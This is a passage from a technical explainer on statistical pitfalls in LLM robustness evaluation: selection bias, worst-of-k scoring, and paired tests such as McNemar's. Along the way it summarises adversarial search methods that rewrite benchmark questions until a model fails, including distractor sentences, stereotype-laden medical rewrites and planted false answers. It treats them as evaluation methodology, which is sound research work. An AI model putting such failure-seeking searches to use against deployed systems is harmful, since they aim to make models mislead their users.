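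For people, unlike for models, most of the drop comes from choosing the worst sentence. A random sentence lowers their score by 3.4 points, and choosing the worst lowers it by a further 9.7. Jia and Liang explain that if five groups of people answered the same unchanged question, at least one group would probably make a mistake. They therefore recommend AddOneSent as the more meaningful test for people. The same reasoning applies to a language model with a solve probability below 1.

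Some of the extra 10-point drop for the models may not be luck, since some sentences may be more distracting than others. Jia and Liang tested this by choosing the sentences that hurt one model most and giving them to another. The strongest of their four main systems scored 46.9 with random sentences, 34.2 with sentences chosen against it, and about 39 with sentences chosen against systems of a different design. So the sentences chosen against other systems produced roughly two thirds of this system's extra drop.

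### The most harmful of several perturbation types

Researchers often try several types of perturbation, such as new names, typos and reordered sentences, and report the most damaging one as their main result. Because they choose between average scores, the false drop is smaller than in a worst-of-k score, which takes the worst result for each question.

If a model answers 100 items from the running example once as a baseline and once under each of ten types of perturbation that have no effect, its score for each type is the average of 100 right or wrong answers. A single item contributes a variance of θ(1 − θ), which averages 0.8 − 0.667 = 0.133 across the benchmark, so the standard deviation of a score is √(0.133/100), or about 3.65 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, which here is 5.6 points.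 With 20 types, the lowest is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, or 6.8 points.

| Harmless types tried | Apparent cost of the worst type, 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 6.8 points | 2.2 points |

Luck in the baseline run doesn't affect these averages, because it shifts the apparent drop for every type by the same amount and is as likely to be good as bad. It still matters in any single study, since a lucky baseline makes all ten types look harmful. If every type had its own baseline run, each comparison would contain two sources of noise, and the worst of the ten would appear to lower the score by 7.9 points.

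A larger benchmark solves most of this problem, but it does not do the same for a worst-of-k score. With the same thousand answers (100 items under ten perturbation types), averaging each type and then taking the lowest average gives 74%, while taking the worst answer to each item and then averaging gives 29%.

In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) screened 17 published attack methods and kept the two that seemed best at harming one model more than others. If all 17 methods were harmless, the worst would still appear to lower the score by about 4 points on the 285 multiple-choice questions in their experiments, assuming the noise level of the running example. Most of the drops they report are larger. The search that each method carries out on every question is a bigger source of luck than the choice among methods.

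### Searching for an edit that makes the model fail

An automated attack tries one edit after another and typically stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. If the researcher counts that answer in the final score, an item is scored as correct only if the model answers correctly after every edit. With up to m harmless edits per item, the expected score is E[θᵐ]. In the running example this is 29% for 10 edits and 4% for 100. In real attacks, chance lowers the score less than these figures suggest, because a model tends to give the same answer to edits that differ by a single word.

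Running the model again on the edited questions shows which failures came from rerun noise. If all of them did, the score would return to 80%. But if decoding is deterministic, the second run will reproduce every wrong answer, including those where the search happened to find an unlucky wording. The model does miss these edited questions, but that doesn't show that edits of this kind are harmful in general. To test that, the researcher needs new edits of the same kind, or other models.

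In another test, Jia and Liang searched for ten-word strings, often gibberish, that would distract a particular model when added to the paragraph. Strings found by searching against one system lowered its score from 75.5 to 4.8. The same system scored 50 to 57 on strings found by searching against systems of a different design, so most of the drop was specific to the model used in the search.

Dubrovsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. They edited questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, by replacing words until a target model failed. Accuracy fell by 12 to 22 points for the target models and by 5 to 9 points for other models on the same edited questions. They then restricted the search to edits that made the target fail while two reference models still answered correctly.

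Luck alone can produce edits that make the target model fail while both reference models answer correctly. Suppose all three models solve any version of any item with probability 0.8, with all outcomes independent. A harmless edit then has a 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%, chance of producing this pattern. After ten edits per item, the search would find at least one such edit for about 75% of the items, which would look like a weakness specific to the target. It would find such edits just as often if either reference model were the target instead.

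In 2026, *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* used this kind of constrained search on the same set of MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by 38 to 44 percentage points for the target models (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B), by at most 4 points for the reference models, and by at most 10 points for models that had played no part in the search.

The reference models show only a small drop because the search rejected edits that harmed them. The unseen models are a better guide to how harmful the edits are in general, because their answers weren't used to choose the edits. Their drop is at most about a quarter of the targets' drop. The rest of the targets' drop could come from a weakness specific to the target, luck in the search, or both. Each of the three models fell by about the same amount when it was the target, as we would expect if this kind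 of search can find failing edits for almost any model.

Running the target again on the same edited questions would show how many of the failures recur. The study's abstract mentions models held out from the search, but no held-out runs of the target. Dubrovsky and colleagues used a very similar procedure, and their methods section doesn't describe a separate scoring run either. But they set the temperature to 0 and allowed only single-token answers, so rerun noise was probably low and most failures would probably recur. Redraw noise is the greater concern, and rerunning the same edited questions wouldn't reduce it.

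*Selective Perturbations* offers some evidence that the failures aren't just luck. On manual inspection, Qwen3.5-9B seemed to fail more often after crude substitutions that damaged key technical terms, and Gemma-3-12B after mild changes such as near-synonyms or different capitalisation. But it is easy to see patterns in selected failures. A stronger, split-sample test would make new edits of each kind to other questions and check whether the two models still differ.

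### When the worst version is the one that matters

There is a good case for worst-of-k scores. An attacker who can keep rewording a request can use whichever version gets the worst result. The worst result also matters to a user who needs every answer to be right, such as a company that runs the same calculation on ten sets of figures and can't use the result if one is wrong. All ten of the company's results will be right only 29% of the time, so the 80% average would be badly misleading.

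A worst-of-k score also gives information that the average doesn't. In Zou and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a higher average than Qwen2-VL-72B (60.5% versus 55.1%) but solved all ten variants of slightly fewer questions (26.9% versus 28.3%), so it has no lead for a user who needs consistency.

However, worst-case accuracy is only meaningful when k, the number of variants tested per question, is stated, and the name "worst case" is misleading. DynaMath tests ten variants of each question, but about 17% of its questions have more than a million possible variants. With 100 variants, the score would probably be lower. The right number depends on the use, since an attacker with a thousand attempts is more likely to encounter a wrong answer than a company running ten calculations.

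People don't always solve every version of a problem they know how to solve, but the argument linking these scores to reasoning expects a model that reasons properly to do so. Xu and colleagues looked up students' results on 100 problems from their homework system. Students got 56.5% right on the first attempt and 96.1% by the last. Some may have learned the method in between, but many had probably just made a slip. Calculation errors were also the largest category when Xu and colleagues examined o1-mini's mistakes, and such an error can easily affect one version and not the next.

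The human baseline in DynaMath, 77.3%, is an average rather than a worst-case score. If people had a 77.3% chance of getting each variant right, independently of the others, they would get all ten variants right for only 8% of the questions.

Memorisation can widen the gap. When Xu and colleagues trained a small model on one version of part of the test set, the reasoning gap rose from 3.4 points with 5% of the test set to 4.6 points with 20%. But a wide gap is weak evidence of memorisation, because ordinary errors produce one too. Zou and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by checking whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept giving the same answer after the question changed. It did so in about seven (4.1%) of the 171 questions it got wrong. Misread figures accounted for a third of its errors.

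A better test of memorisation compares the average score on the original items with the average score on new versions. If a model has memorised the originals, its average should fall when the numbers change, provided the new numbers are no harder. In the running example, the average stays at 80% however many harmless versions the researcher adds. Researchers can use worst-case scores in such a test only after correcting for their noise floor, the value they would take if the perturbation had no effect.

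## Which published evaluations selected items this way, and was the bias measured?

Researchers have measured this bias in a well-known image recognition test, where it accounted for more than two thirds of the reported drop. Several language model studies have also selected items or perturbations by their results, but the published figures rarely show how much of the drop came from selection.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues published ImageNet-v2, a new counterpart to ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, yet models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The study compared two different sets of items instead of perturbing one set, and the selection used people's votes instead of a model's answers. But the bias arises in the same way, from selecting on a noisy measurement.

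### Photographs with lucky votes

To build ImageNet, researchers collected candidate photographs from sites such as Flickr and paid online annotators to pick out the ones that matched a label, such as "goldfish". An image's *selection frequency* is the share of annotators who accept its label. Images with a low selection frequency are often confusing or mislabelled, and models do worse on them.

Recht and colleagues therefore matched the new images to the old ones on selection frequency. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish would come from candidates in that range. The two sets should then have been equally clear.

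Each reading came from only about ten annotators, so images that differ in clarity could get the same score. Suppose there are two kinds of image: clear ones, which 80% of annotators accept, and unclear ones, which 50% accept. A clear image has a 30% chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten, and an unclear one has a 4% chance. In a collection where unclear images outnumber clear ones five to one, 42% of the images with eight votes are unclear. In a second collection, where clear images outnumber unclear ones five to one, only 3% are. New annotators would accept the eight-vote images about 67% of the time in the first collection and 79% in the second.

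The Flickr candidates were probably worse on average than the images in ImageNet, which had already passed a quality filter. A high selection frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by mixing images from both sets and showing each one to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. Recht and colleagues had reported a slightly higher average for ImageNet-v2 (73%) than for ImageNet (71%).

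Both averages rose in the new measurement, perhaps because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only annotators with good records. That probably doesn't explain why the order reversed, since the annotators couldn't tell which set an image came from. The original votes also contain the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per candidate and held back the rest, the five votes overstated the selection frequency of the chosen images by 2 to 3 points. Matching on five votes instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the votes caused part of the gap.

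### How much of the gap remained

To measure how much this had lowered accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the ImageNet-v2 images to match ImageNet's distribution of selection frequencies, then recalculated each model's accuracy. With the 40 new votes per image, the average accuracy gap between the two datasets fell from 11.7 to 5.7 points.

Forty votes still give a noisy estimate, so this adjustment contains a smaller version of the original bias. Engstrom and colleagues tried two ways of removing it. One was the jackknife, a standard statistical method that recalculates the result with one annotator left out at a time. It uses the changes to estimate how strongly the result depends on the number of annotators, and from that the remaining bias.

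The other way was to model the noise. Engstrom and colleagues treated each vote as a coin toss whose chance of success is the image's true selection frequency. They estimated the distribution of true frequencies by fitting a mixture of three Beta distributions to the votes, and fitted a smooth curve for accuracy as a function of true frequency.

| Adjustment for selection frequency | Average accuracy gap (points) |
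|---|---|
| None beyond the original matching | 11.7 |
| Reweighting with 40 votes per image | 5.7 |
| Reweighting with the jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| Model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 |

The model leaves 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 unexplained. The two corrections rest on different assumptions, but their estimates differ by only a point, which makes the result more believable. Engstrom and colleagues think the jackknife corrects too little.

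The remaining gap could reflect a real difference between the photographs or overfitting to the original test set. It could also include more bias, because the statistical model doesn't account for some annotators accepting images more readily than others. Annotators had also accepted ImageNet's photographs on two occasions several years apart, but had accepted ImageNet-v2's only on the later one.

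The correction also weakened Recht and colleagues' finding that better models seemed to lose less accuracy on the new images. They had measured a gain of about 1.13 points on ImageNet-v2 for each point gained on ImageNet. After the correction, the gain was 1.01 ± 0.09 points, which is consistent with no such advantage.

### Maths problems with an irrelevant sentence

In language-model studies, researchers usually select on a model's answers. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4. The added sentence gives her mother's monthly rent as $10. Codex, an OpenAI model, subtracted the rent and answered $66 instead of $76.

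Shi and colleagues drew 1,000 problems at random and chose an "easy" subset of 100 that at least one of their prompting techniques could solve. Their test, GSM-IC, contains thousands of altered versions of these 100 problems, and they used 4,000 of those versions. The baseline was each technique's own accuracy on the 100 unaltered problems, so it was below 100%. Except in the majority-voting experiments, each technique answered each problem once, with greedy decoding.

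We can adapt the null-drop formula to this design. Let μ be a technique's accuracy without selection and b its baseline score on the chosen problems. A fraction ρ of the difference b − μ reflects lasting differences between problems, so the null drop is at most (1 − ρ)(b − μ). It may be smaller, because a problem that one technique missed but another solved is probably easier than the average missed problem.

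For chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a worked solution with its steps, μ was 60.3% and b was 95.0%. If ρ were between 0.59 and 0.95, as measured on a code benchmark, the null drop would be at most 2 to 14 points. The actual drop was 22.6 points, to 72.4%.

The table divides the results by sentence type. Off-topic sentences mention things like somebody's shoe size, while in-topic sentences relate to the problem's subject. Least-to-most prompting has the model first break a problem into smaller questions, and program prompting has it write a short program that computes the answer.

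| Prompting technique (Codex) | GSM8K, no selection | 100 chosen problems | With off-topic sentence | With in-topic sentence | Highest null drop for ρ of 0.59 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 60.3% | 95.0% | 80.7% | 63.1% | 2 to 14 points |
| Least to most | 59.8% | 94.0% | 83.4% | 70.8% | 2 to 14 points |
| Program | 59.8% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 44.1% | 1 to 10 points |

With off-topic sentences, chain-of-thought accuracy fell 14.3 points and least-to-most accuracy fell 10.6 points. Selection alone could produce drops of about this size. In-topic sentences lowered the scores by a further 13 to 19 points. Selection can't explain that difference, because Shi and colleagues added both kinds of sentence to the same base problems, so lucky baseline answers would affect both sets of scores in the same way. The models were therefore distracted, but the drop from the baseline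 probably overstates how much.

The estimate of the null drop is rough because ρ comes from other models and another kind of task. It was also measured on reruns, which don't include the redraw noise that an added sentence brings. If ρ is one sixth, as in the running example, the null drop for chain of thought could be as large as 29 points, more than the whole observed drop. The null drop can't be calculated for text-davinci-003, the other model in the study, because Shi and colleagues don't report its accuracy without selection. Its accuracy fell less, from 80.0% to 68.4% with chain of thought and from 81.0% to 76.3% with least-to-most prompting.

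One of the paper's main findings is that no technique could consistently solve more than 18% of the base problems. This is a worst-of-k score with about 40 versions per problem, and 40 harmless versions would lower the score in the running example from 80% to 9%. But with majority voting over 20 answers per problem, chain-of-thought accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the added sentence usually made a right answer less likely but still possible.

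Later work also supports a real effect. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of reasoning steps, letting them control exactly what distractions to include. They found that irrelevant context affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic.

### Attack success rates and a fact about cats

Studies of automated attacks often report an *attack success rate*, the share of solved items for which the attack finds a version that the model gets wrong. This rate combines both kinds of selection, because the attack starts from right answers and stops at the first wrong one. If the attack can try up to m harmless edits per item, the expected rate is 1 − E[θᵐ⁺¹]/μ. In the running example, the rate is 17% for one edit and 80% for 20 edits.

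Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, gave 2,000 maths problems to DeepSeek V3 and kept the 1,618 it answered correctly. Its accuracy of 81% was almost the same as in the running example. GPT-4o then rewrote each remaining problem up to 20 times, usually by adding words before or after it, stopping if DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly. This happened for 574 problems (35%).

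In the running example, harmless edits would have a success rate much higher than 35%, so that figure doesn't show that the rewrites did any harm. They may still have done some, because DeepSeek V3 may have been able to solve many of the original problems every time. Repeated runs on the unchanged problems would settle the question, but the published counts don't include any.

Rajeev and colleagues then gave the 574 successful rewrites to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, which missed 114 of them. When people checked these apparent failures, about 60% of the rewritten problems still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, or 10% of the 574. R1 may also have missed some of these problems in their original form.

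The test that followed the search has a much better baseline. Rajeev and colleagues took three sentences from the successful rewrites, each general enough to follow any maths problem, and added them to 225 problems sampled without regard to whether the models could solve them. They ran the original and altered problems several times each (the paper gives the number of runs as six in one place and ten in another). R1 answered the unchanged problems incorrectly 1.50% of the time.

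The table shows how many times more often the models were wrong with each sentence, assuming the paper numbers the sentences in the same order throughout. The smaller model is a version of Qwen trained on R1's answers.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| A fact about how much cats sleep | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
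| A question whether the answer could be around 175 | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

The paper's headline claim, that the sentences triple the error rate, comes from the last row. A failure in that row means that at least one of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, but the paper compares the failure rate with the error rate for a single attempt. If R1 had a 1.5% chance of error on every attempt and the sentences had no effect, it would fail at least once in three attempts 4.4% of the time, compared with the reported 4.5%. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the reported rate is 8.0%.

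These calculated rates are upper limits because a model tends to miss the same hard problems repeatedly, so the true noise floor could be well below 4.4%. But the tripling isn't evidence of an effect unless the model also gets three attempts at each unchanged problem.

The rows for single sentences make a fairer comparison. R1 made twice as many errors with the question about 175, which is a misleading hint as well as an irrelevant addition. If the numbering is consistent, the fact about cats made no difference to R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. These ratios are all based on few errors. Six runs of 225 problems give 1,350 answers, so an error rate of 1.5% is about 20 errors. A handful of problems could account for a doubling to 40, and the results have no confidence intervals.

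Rajeev and colleagues also report that R1's answers became more than twice as long in 16.2% of cases. This figure needs a noise floor too, because the length of a model's answer varies between runs on the same problem.

### Medical questions rewritten until the model fails

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar search to 1,181 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 added details about the patient that appealed to stereotypes but were not meant to change the correct answer. In one question about a six-year-old with sickle cell disease, it added that the family were poor immigrants who relied on herbal remedies, and the target model changed its answer to a different blood disorder.

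The attack began only if the target model had just answered the original question correctly. GPT-4 then made up to five attack attempts, stopping at the target's first wrong answer. Ness and colleagues repeated the procedure five times per question at temperature 1.0, so rerun noise was present throughout.

Accuracy after the attacks is measured over all the questions, including those the model missed at the start, so the baseline isn't artificially 100%. But a question counts as solved only if the model answers the original and every attempted rewrite correctly, so the score is the worst of up to six answers. Even if the added details had no effect, a model that starts at 90% could end up anywhere from 53% to 90%. After five attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored close to the human average of 76.6%, which is well within that range.

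Ness and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less with each further attempt, and took this as a sign that accuracy was settling at a new level. But harmless rewrites also produce a flattening curve. In the running example, the first attempt lowers the score by 13 points and the fifth by 4, although the score would approach zero with enough attempts.

The paper does discuss the possibility that an attack succeeds by chance, and it includes a test for individual cases. For each case tested, GPT-4 wrote 30 control versions that kept the length and sentence structure of the added text but replaced its content. For example, the immigrant parents became researchers, and the herbal remedies became modern medical treatments. The test measures how often a control changes the model's probability of a right answer by at least as much as the attack did.

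Ness and colleagues ran this test on a few successful attacks against GPT-3.5 that their medical experts had picked as interesting. The paper mentions four cases but lists five p-values: below 1/30, 0.1, 0.16, 0.5 and 0.63. So in most cases, ordinary details of the same length often affected the model as much as the stereotypes did. Even the lowest p-value is weak evidence, because if no attack had any effect, at least one of five such tests would still give a value below 1/30 about 15% of the time. The test also favours the attacks, since GPT-4 had kept rewriting each attack until the model failed, while the controls were single attempts.

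The same problem affects the paper's findings about explanations. In 10 to 20% of successful attacks on the two GPT models, the model's written reasoning mentioned none of the added details. Ness and colleagues call such explanations unfaithful, on the grounds that the added details must have caused the change of answer. But if the model would have changed its answer on a rerun anyway, the explanation did not omit a cause of the change.

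A similar-looking medical study, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), did not select questions by whether models had solved the originals. It took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them, and all six models answered all 68 in both forms.

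Accuracy fell by 9 points for DeepSeek R1, from 92.6% to 83.8%, and by 38 points for Llama 3.3 70B, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Regression to the mean can't produce these drops, because nobody chose the questions based on the models' answers. The drops may not reveal a lack of reasoning, though, since picking "None of the other answers" means ruling out every other option, which may be harder than recognising the right one.

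### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Some benchmarks select in the opposite direction and keep only questions that models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions released in 2025, screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer, so those models' low scores were partly a result of the design. Its developers acknowledge that models can still get some of the remaining questions right by chance and caution that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

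This kind of filter, which keeps only the questions a model failed, produces the null drop in reverse. Suppose a model solves 20% of 1,000 candidate questions on average, with solve probabilities distributed as Beta(1,4). Filtering out the questions it solves in one run leaves about 800, on which its score is 0%. In a second run it would solve about 133 of them, a false gain of 17 points.

Even if the developers keep only the questions the model misses in all five runs, the false gain is still 10 points. It would be smaller if the pool contained many questions the model can never solve, as a collection of very hard questions probably does.

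Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model also solves 20% of the candidate questions, but its strengths are unrelated to those of the model used as the filter. It will score about 20% on the kept questions, while the first model will score 17% in a fresh run. The second model would look slightly better only because the developers didn't use its answers to choose the questions.

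## How should paired results be tested?

Even when a study perturbs every item rather than a selected subset, the score can fall by chance. To judge whether chance could explain a drop, researchers need to count the items the model answered correctly only before the perturbation and those it answered correctly only after, not just compare the two scores. The usual method is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

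### Four possible outcomes for each item

Suppose a researcher perturbs all 1,000 items of the running example, and this time the perturbation makes them slightly harder. Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 76.7%. Each item now belongs to one of four groups:

| | Right after perturbation | Wrong after perturbation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in baseline run | 650 | 150 (lost, b) | 800 |
| Wrong in baseline run | 117 (gained, c) | 83 | 200 |
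| Total | 767 | 233 | 1,000 |

The 650 items that the model solved both times add the same amount to both scores, and the 83 it missed both times add nothing to either. The drop therefore depends only on the lost items (b) and the gained items (c), which statisticians call "discordant pairs". The drop equals (b − c)/n, where n is the number of items, or 33/1,000.

The total number of flips doesn't show whether accuracy has changed. The model flipped on 267 items here, and it would flip on about as many if the perturbation were harmless. But then we would expect about 133 losses and 133 gains instead of 150 and 117.

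### McNemar's test

If the perturbation has no effect, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the 267 flips are like 267 tosses of a fair coin. We would expect 133.5 losses, with a standard deviation of √267/2, or about 8.2. The observed 150 is two standard deviations above that. McNemar's statistic is the square of this distance, which simplifies to

(b − c)²/(b + c) = 33²/267 = 4.08.

If the perturbation has no effect, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of studies. A value of 4.08 gives a p-value of about 0.04, which means that such a perturbation would produce an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

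The approximation is poor when there are few flips, but then the coin-toss probabilities are easy to calculate exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method solves eight that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved. The chance that nine fair coins split 8 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 20/512, or 0.039. The chi-squared approximation gives 0.02. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 flips.

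With five or fewer flips, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. Even if all five go the same way, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

For larger counts, the choice of version matters only in borderline cases, but the running example is one of them, with an exact p-value very close to 0.05. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar case on a public leaderboard. Two models differed by 0.46 percentage points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The chi-squared version gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gave 0.054.

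Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue against the exact version because it is too cautious. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The differences were small in Kotawala's simulations. Tests that should have detected a real difference 80% of the time did so about 79% of the time with the chi-squared and mid-p versions, and 76% with the exact one. Researchers should choose a version before they see the results so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they want.

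### The size of the drop and the value of pairing

A p-value doesn't show how large the effect is, so researchers should also report a confidence interval for the drop. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

which is 1.63 percentage points here. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 3.3-point drop, from about 0.1 to 6.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with almost no harm and with a loss nearly twice as large as the observed one. The interval relies on a normal approximation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

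If the researcher treated the two runs as independent samples, the same scores would give a standard error of 1.84 points and an interval from about −0.3 to 6.9, which includes zero.

The extra precision comes from using the same items twice. If the two runs used different sets of 1,000 items, one set might happen to be easier, and the interval would have to allow for that. When both runs use the same set, item difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels in the difference.

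Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this as a formula for comparing two models, A and B, which works equally well for one model under two conditions:

paired variance = unpaired variance − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n.

Here x is a model's expected score on an item, which for right-or-wrong answers is the probability that the model answers correctly. The covariance is positive if the same items tend to be easy in both conditions. Luck doesn't contribute to the covariance, because luck in one run is independent of luck in the other.

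Miller's worked example understates how much pairing reduces the variance. For two models with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, it gives a reduction of a third, from 1/6 to 1/9 (before dividing by n). But the formula gives 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, so pairing halves the variance.

Measurements on real benchmarks also suggest that pairing cuts the variance by about half. Kotawala compared five open models on four benchmarks and found that, across 40 comparisons, an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes pairing.) Wang found that on many benchmarks the variance of a paired difference is close to the variance of a single model's score, which is half the variance of an unpaired difference.

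The reduction is smaller in the worked example, at 21%, because the correlation between the two runs is only 0.22. With a correlation of 0.5, the same 3.3-point drop would have an interval from about 0.7 to 5.9 points.

A perturbation study compares a model with itself, so if the perturbation has no effect, the correlation between the two runs is the intraclass correlation ρ. A benchmark with a high ρ therefore has a small null drop and gives a precise paired test.

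### Two studies that publish both counts

Readers can't calculate McNemar's statistic from the two scores alone. A fall from 80.0% to 76.7% on 1,000 items could be 33 losses and no gains, or 233 losses and 200 gains. The p-value would be about one in 100 million in the first case and 0.11 in the second. Some recent studies of prompt changes report losses and gains separately.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested whether models adopt a false answer planted in a passage they are given. The baseline prompt told the model to give the answer it believed correct if the passage contradicted its knowledge. A second prompt told it to check the passage and then base its answer mainly on it. The questions were about events the models could have known about from their training.

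With the second prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini started to adopt the false answer on 976 questions and stopped adopting it on 6. That is a net rise of 53.2 percentage points across 1,825 questions, with a 95% interval of about 51 to 55. Noise moves questions in both directions, so it can't explain a split of 976 to 6.

The counts were less one-sided for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Lai and Huang tested on 1,802 questions about more recent events. It stopped adopting the false answer on 247 questions. Its overall rate of adopting false answers fell by 10.7 points, or about 193 questions, so it must have started adopting the false answer on about 54 others.

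*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports much smaller counts. In one comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed problems before a change of prompt and 18 after it, with four gains and one loss. The p-value is 0.38, and the interval runs from −7 to +37 points. Sonnet 5.5 had two gains and three losses, and its interval runs from −28 to +19 points. With only five flips for each model, the test could not have given a significant result, so these results don't show that the prompt makes no difference.

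### Why the test doesn't correct for selection

Suppose the perturbation has no effect. In the full data, the 133 losses and 133 gains cancel, so McNemar's statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1. Keeping only the 800 items solved before perturbation removes all the gains and none of the losses.

| Items kept, with a harmless perturbation | Lost (b) | Gained (c) | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
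| All 1,000 | 133 | 133 | 0 |
| The 800 solved at baseline | 133 | 0 | 133 |
| The 200 missed at baseline | 0 | 133 | 133 |

For the 800 solved items, the exact p-value is 2⁻¹³², or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 14.0 to 19.2 points, although the true effect is zero. The same test on the 200 missed items would give equally strong evidence that the perturbation helps.

McNemar's test calculates how surprising the split would be if losses and gains were equally likely. The calculation is correct, but the assumption is false because the selection has made gains impossible. A larger benchmark doesn't help, because the p-value shrinks as the number of losses grows.

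Choosing the worst of several versions doesn't leave a warning as obvious as a zero in the gains column. Suppose the researcher keeps all 1,000 items and reports a worst-of-5 score on harmless versions. Compared with a single baseline run, the model will lose about 400 items and gain about 44. The test statistic is about 285, and a reader can't tell from the two counts that the model had five chances to fail each perturbed item but only one at baseline.

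The test does work on selected items if both results come from runs that played no part in the selection. For example, the researcher could use one run to choose the 800 solved items, then create two new versions of each item, one with the perturbation and one without, and test the model on both. If the perturbation is harmless, the model will solve about 667 items in each set, with about 95 losses (items solved only without the perturbation) and about 95 gains (items solved only with it).

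One of the analyses in Lai and Huang's study has this structure. They asked each model every question without a passage and called a question "known" if the model answered correctly. They compared the two prompts on the known questions, using a separate answer for each prompt. For o4-mini, adoption of the false answer rose by 60.4 points on known questions and by 41.1 on the others. Some of the known questions were probably lucky guesses, but that luck doesn't favour either prompt.

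### Testing several perturbations

Researchers who try several types of perturbation on the same items can first test whether accuracy differs between any of them. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to k conditions. If C is the number of items solved in one condition, R is the number of conditions in which the model solves a particular item, and N is the total number of right answers, then

Q = (k − 1)(k ΣC² − N²)/(kN − ΣR²).

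The first sum runs over conditions and the second over items. As in McNemar's test, items with the same result in every condition have no effect on Q. With two conditions, the formula reduces to (b − c)²/(b + c). If the conditions have no effect on the results, Q averages about k − 1, so with ten conditions it averages about 9 and exceeds 16.9 in 5% of studies.

A significant Q doesn't show which condition differs, so researchers usually follow it with paired tests, and they need to allow for the number of tests. If ten harmless types of perturbation each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten p-values would have to be below 0.005. The p-value of 0.04 in the worked example would be far from significant if the researcher had tried nine other perturbations.

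Holm's method controls the same risk but is less strict. It compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Either correction works only if the researcher counts every perturbation tried, including those left out of the paper.

Papers differ in how they account for multiple tests. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which changes the gender, style or format of patient descriptions, uses a significance threshold of 0.01 to allow for five tests. Lai and Huang name one comparison as their main test, describe the others as exploratory, and do not correct across all of them. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* applies Holm's method to 40 tests, which is cautious but demanding for 20 problems. To pass the first step,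 a new prompt would have to change the outcome on at least 11 of the 20 problems, all in the same direction.

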